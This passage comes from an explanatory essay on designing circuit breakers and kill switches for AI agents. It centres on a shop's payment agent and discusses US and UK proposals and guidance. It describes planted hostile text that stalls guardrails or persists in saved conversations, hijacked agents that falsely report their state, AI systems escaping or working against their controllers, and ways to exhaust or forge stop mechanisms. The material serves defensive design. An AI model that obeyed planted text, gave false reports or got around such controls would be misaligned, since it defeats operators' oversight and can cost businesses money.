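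Each stricter step should also require a different kind of evidence. If 40 attempted payments a minute trigger a throttle and 80 trigger a freeze, an attacker who can trigger the throttle can trigger the freeze by sending more invoices. The shop could instead freeze the agent when completed payments have gone to bank accounts that aren't in the shop's supplier records. Junk invoices can't trigger that freeze unless the agent pays the wrong people, in which case the shop should freeze it.

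While the evidence builds up, a thief may still be taking money. The most the shop can lose before the next step is

largest loss = payments allowed per minute × largest payment × minutes until the next step

If the throttle allows 20 payments a minute of up to $200 each, and stronger evidence takes ten minutes to appear, the shop could lose $40,000. A throttle of two payments a minute would cut this to $4,000, but it would delay 90% of genuine payments whenever an attacker tripped it. The designer has to weigh the potential loss against these delays, and finding evidence faster reduces both.

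### Saving the work

If a halted agent must restart all its tasks, the attacker destroys work as well as delaying it. The payment agent could avoid this by recording each step as it finishes: which invoice it is paying, who approved it, and whether the bank has accepted the payment.

A halt could still come just after the agent sends a payment but before it records the payment. On restarting, the agent would pay the same invoice again. The shop can prevent this by giving every payment a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

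Saving an agent's work can also preserve the attack. The string that stopped Claude kept working because it was in the stored conversation, and a full copy of an agent's state would include that conversation. A safer design would keep the facts about each task in fixed database fields, separate from the text the agent has read, and restart the agent with only those fields. The agent would lose some useful context, such as a customer's explanation of a complaint, and might have to ask for it again.

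Even when nothing is lost, a short halt can cause a long delay. If 20 payments arrive each minute, an hour's halt would leave 1,200 waiting. A payment agent that can make 30 a minute would then reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so it would need two more hours to catch up, and about 3,600 payments would be late in total. A faster agent wouldn't necessarily help, because making 40 payments a minute would trip its breaker again. The breaker could allow a higher rate for payments that were already waiting when it tripped, because the attacker can't add to them afterwards, though some of them may be junk.

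### Removing the cause before the reset

An operator who resets a breaker without removing whatever tripped it can expect another trip or, if the danger was real, more damage. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) gives a similar warning about disasters in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. If responders lift drastic measures, such as disconnecting data centres, before they remove the threat, the original situation returns. In the shop, a service agent that returns to the same queue would read the same hostile message, and restarting a hijacked agent would give it back to the attacker.

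Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as a runaway feedback loop between agents. Breaking the links ends the loop, so operators can investigate and reset quickly. Against an AI system working to defeat its controllers, he recommends measures that people authorise deliberately and keep in place until they verify that the system is no longer a threat.

Forced trips don't fit neatly into this division because an adversary is setting off a device meant for accidents. A quick reset lets the attacker trip the breaker again, while a long investigation before resetting gives them the outage they wanted.

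The shop can avoid some of this dilemma by quickly restarting the agent from its last known good state and setting aside everything it has read since, to be released more slowly. If that includes messages from sixty customers, those customers have to wait, but the agent can serve everyone else. Nobody has to identify the hostile message before the agent goes back to work.

Staff can then look for what tripped the breaker, using an isolated copy of the agent that has no working tools. They give the copy half the messages, see whether the breaker trips, and keep dividing whichever half contains the cause. If one message trips the breaker every time, six rounds are enough to find it among sixty. If the message trips it only half the time, staff have to test each half repeatedly, and five runs of the half containing the message would still miss it about 3% of the time.

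This method assumes that the agent has not been compromised. If an attacker has stolen its credentials or altered its stored memory, the shop also needs new credentials and a clean copy of the agent. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a safe mode for diagnostics and keeping them there until someone has fully verified that the threat is gone. In safe mode, the payment agent could prepare payments, but a person would have to release them.

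The half-open state also needs protection, because one bad order among the five trial orders keeps the shop's breaker open. If the shop used five test orders of its own, the attacker couldn't supply the bad one. They could still make the tests fail by overloading the service, but that usually takes much more traffic than a single bad order.

### Letting stops expire

A stop with no time limit lasts until someone ends it, and an attacker can create more stops than people can review, as in the company with 1,000 agents. If each quarantine there ended after two hours unless someone renewed it, the eleven trips an hour would leave at most 22 agents in quarantine at once.

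But reviewers could still check only four of every eleven agents, so the other seven would return unchecked, including any that a thief had hijacked. A safer rule would restore only abilities whose effects the company can easily undo. After two hours, a payment agent could answer questions and prepare payments again, but it couldn't send money until somebody had reviewed the trip. Expiry would keep more of the business running, but the company would still need reviewers because agents waiting to regain their payment tools would build up.

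A breaker should renew a quarantine only if it has evidence from after the quarantine began. Otherwise, it could keep renewing the quarantine because of the same ten blocked messages, and the quarantine would be permanent in practice.

Some safety proposals instead stop a system when its permission to operate lapses. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that wouldn't run without a valid operating licence. This would help against an AI system that had escaped its owners and had no licence. But if the licences needed regular renewal, anyone who could block the renewals could also stop legitimate work.

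Gruetzemacher's advice on damaged breakers creates a similar problem. He argues that a system should disconnect if someone compromises its breaker. That is reasonable for one agent's payment tool, since payments would otherwise be unprotected. But if the same rule applied to a breaker covering every agent, an attacker could stop them all by damaging that breaker.

### Asking for approval before a wide stop

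A stop that covers many agents or lasts for days should require stronger evidence and approval from someone whose identity the system can check. The evidence should come from sources that one attacker is unlikely to control at once, such as signed logs and the bank's own records. The shop would need this evidence and approval before exceeding its cap on automatic quarantines or halting all its agents.

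An approver could sign a stop order with a physical security key. The order would name the agents, state when the stop ends, and carry a unique number so that nobody could reuse an old order. A planted web page or a message from a hijacked agent couldn't meet these conditions, however convincing its text.

Requiring two approvers protects against one stolen key, but both must be available. Suppose each approver has a 70% chance of answering within five minutes at night, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key. These figures are invented, and each approver and each key is assumed to be independent.

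| Approvals needed | Chance of approval within five minutes | Chance that a thief can approve a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 49% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 78% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 0.1% |

Two approvals from five people are better than one approval from one person on both counts. Requiring two approvals therefore doesn't have to slow a response if the shop trains enough people. With only two approvers, the shop would fail to get a decision within five minutes about half the time. Assuming that each person's availability is independent is optimistic, though, because an attack on the company's phone system could make all five unreachable at once.

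Gruetzemacher similarly proposes requiring higher-level authorisation for wider measures against a hostile AI. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for massive shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false positive could cause so much harm. He makes an exception for cases where people can no longer carry out such measures, and suggests extreme thresholds for those breakers. But his framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. An attacker who forces a trip targets those steps, so the framework needs a separate way to tell a real emergency from a staged one.

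### When the danger is real

Requiring approval also slows down people who are trying to stop a real danger. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Congress on 2 September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have thirty minutes to verify that an alert is legitimate. The company is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, in which a model acts seriously against its developer's intentions.

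Suppose a hijacked payment agent makes forty fraudulent $200 payments a minute. If nothing can stop it until a person verifies the alert thirty minutes later, the shop loses $240,000. If the breaker automatically removes the payment tool after one minute and asks a person before taking any wider action, the shop loses $8,000. In this case, the narrow automatic stop prevents most of the loss, and an attacker who triggers it can't directly halt the other agents.

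The narrow stop works only if it contains the danger. In the earlier example of an infection spreading among ten agents, an approver who took five minutes to answer could be too late to protect any of them. The shop could add an automatic stop that briefly blocks a few actions for every agent. For example, no agent could send money, delete records or message another agent for five minutes, but all of them could keep reading and preparing work while somebody decided what to do.

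An attacker who could force this pause twelve times an hour would block payments completely. If the shop allowed only two automatic pauses an hour, a thief could use them up and then start stealing. To limit the loss, the shop could let payments resume after the second pause at only two a minute until an approver arrived. If each payment were capped at $200 and the approver took ten minutes, the thief could take at most $4,000. The attacker could still slow the business down, but that is probably better than an endless pause or unrestricted payments.

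A breaker that reacts to completed actions cannot prevent damage that an agent does in a single action. If the payment agent can empty a $100,000 account with one transfer, a breaker that trips two seconds later saves none of the money. It would also trip too late if the service agent emailed the customer database to a stranger.

These cases need limits that apply before the action. The shop could require a person to approve any payment above $200, hold payments for ten minutes so staff can cancel them, and give no agent access to both the full customer database and the open internet. Such limits have drawbacks in normal operation, such as delaying genuine payments.

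Automatic monitoring can help with fast harm only if it checks an action before allowing it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue behavior* (2026) reports that Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous, automated monitoring. He is right that people will often be too slow. But a monitor that checks actions first can also become a bottleneck, as the guardrails did when planted text stalled them.

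Stopping some tasks halfway is itself dangerous. Suppose the stock agent is moving the shop's records to a new system and has deleted the old entries but written only half of the new ones. A freeze at that point could leave the shop selling goods it doesn't have. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane is a physical example of this problem.

A designer can handle many such tasks by deciding beforehand where the agent can safely stop. When the breaker trips, the agent continues to the next safe point within a time limit, or a simple program reverses the unfinished steps. That program also has to determine whether a critical step is under way, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that it is in the middle of one. In the stock example, the agent could write and check all the new entries before deleting any old ones, so a freeze at any moment would leave one complete set.

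This doesn't help with a task that is dangerous both to stop and to continue. If an agent is controlling a machine and the agent's instructions may be hostile, the operator needs a backup controller that can take over at once. An attacker also gains more from forcing a trip in this situation than from forcing one that delays payments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several government agencies, advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice would avoid most of these cases, but it would also rule out the shop's payment agent.

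### Current guidance and proposed laws

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that the NCSC will later replace it with formal guidance. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, an agent's instructions should make clear when it must stop and ask for human approval.

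CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, and to attribute each action to a particular system or user. Attribution would help the shop find out who forced a trip. CIR Magazine describes the shutdown as a way to stop an agent that misbehaves, but an organisation also has to stop outsiders from using it against an agent that is working properly.

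The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It applies to AI systems that took over $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company that offers them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to suspend a particular account or user, cut off access more widely, and shut the system down. The bill therefore covers the makers of the largest models, not businesses that run a few agents on them.

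The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, when it writes the detailed rules, to consider graded responses matched to the severity and urgency of the risk. These include throttling a system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu describes shutdown as a last resort.

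The bill has no rules for authenticating a shutdown order and no provision about anyone who maliciously causes a shutdown. It does count sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage is also an incident, so an attacker might try to provoke such behaviour or fake evidence of it. Faking an incident should be much harder than fooling an automatic breaker, because officials would have to determine that an incident had occurred before ordering a stop.

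A forged order is a more direct risk. A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a real order. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company would therefore have a strong reason to obey a convincing forgery before checking whether it was genuine. The department could reduce this risk by including authentication in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires it to publish.

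The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. A company's petition fails automatically if the department doesn't answer it within five days, so an order can continue because officials did nothing. The company can still ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Ending each order after a few days unless officials renewed it would protect better against mistakes, but a dangerous system might then return if they missed the deadline.

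Congress hasn't passed the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* reported on 26 November 2026 that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models but leave companies, rather than the government, in charge of it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Senator Rand Paul blocked him. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The range of software covered also matters for forced trips, because an attacker could try to set off any required switch.

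Under Kennedy's approach, an attacker would have fewer officials to impersonate or deceive, but the decision would stay with a company that loses revenue whenever it stops its own model. The reported debate was about who should control the switch, which alone doesn't determine how a company would recognise a false emergency.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals from House members. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The Stop Rogue AI Act responds to agents that attack other systems, but verifying who built an agent could also make it harder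 for an attacker to create new agents to file false reports.

### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can test a breaker by listing who can influence its trigger signal, then measuring how hard it is to trip, how much of the system a trip affects, how long recovery takes and how often the breaker misses real dangers. The list should include people with indirect influence. If the stock agent reads suppliers' emails and the payment agent relies on the stock agent, then anyone who can email the stock agent may be able to influence the payment breaker.

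To measure how much an attacker needs to trip a breaker, the reviewer can try to trip it in an isolated copy of the system and record the fewest accounts, messages or dollars that work. Some attacks work only part of the time, so one failed attempt doesn't rule an attack out. The reviewer should take separate measurements for a stranger, a customer, a supplier and a hijacked agent, because each starts with different access.

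The reviewer should test reach and recovery under normal load, since an idle system has no backlog. The reviewer should also leave the hostile material in place and see whether the breaker trips again after a reset. Recovery time runs until the delayed work is finished, not just until the agent restarts. To check whether the breaker misses dangers, the reviewer can use harmless test cases that should trip it.

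The table shows results for the shop's payment agent with two designs. All the figures are invented.

| Payment agent's breaker | Who can influence the signal | Cost to trip | Reach | Time to recover | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts all payments at 40 attempts a minute | Suppliers, the stock agent, people who email the stock agent | One supplier account and 20 fake invoices | All payments, about 3,600 of them late | 3 hours | 12 of 60 (20%) |
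| Holds one supplier's payments at 5 attempts a minute | The same people and agents | One supplier account and 5 fake invoices | That supplier's payments | 20 minutes | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The second design is easier to trip, but a hostile supplier who trips it delays only their own payments. To delay a competitor's payments, they would have to take over the competitor's account or get the stock agent to submit invoices in the competitor's name. A reviewer who considered only how hard each design is to trip would wrongly prefer the first.

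The second design also misses six more of the test cases, all of them thefts spread across many supplier accounts. If the shop's maximum miss rate is 20%, this design fails. (Sixty cases give only a rough estimate. With 12 misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.)

The shop could keep the limit for each supplier and add a throttle when total payments reach forty a minute, not counting payments it has already held. That might catch the six thefts, but the reviewer would have to run the cases again to find out. Each supplier account could add at most four attempts a minute before the shop held its payments, so an attacker would need at least five accounts to add the twenty attempts that trip the throttle, and tripping it would only slow payments.
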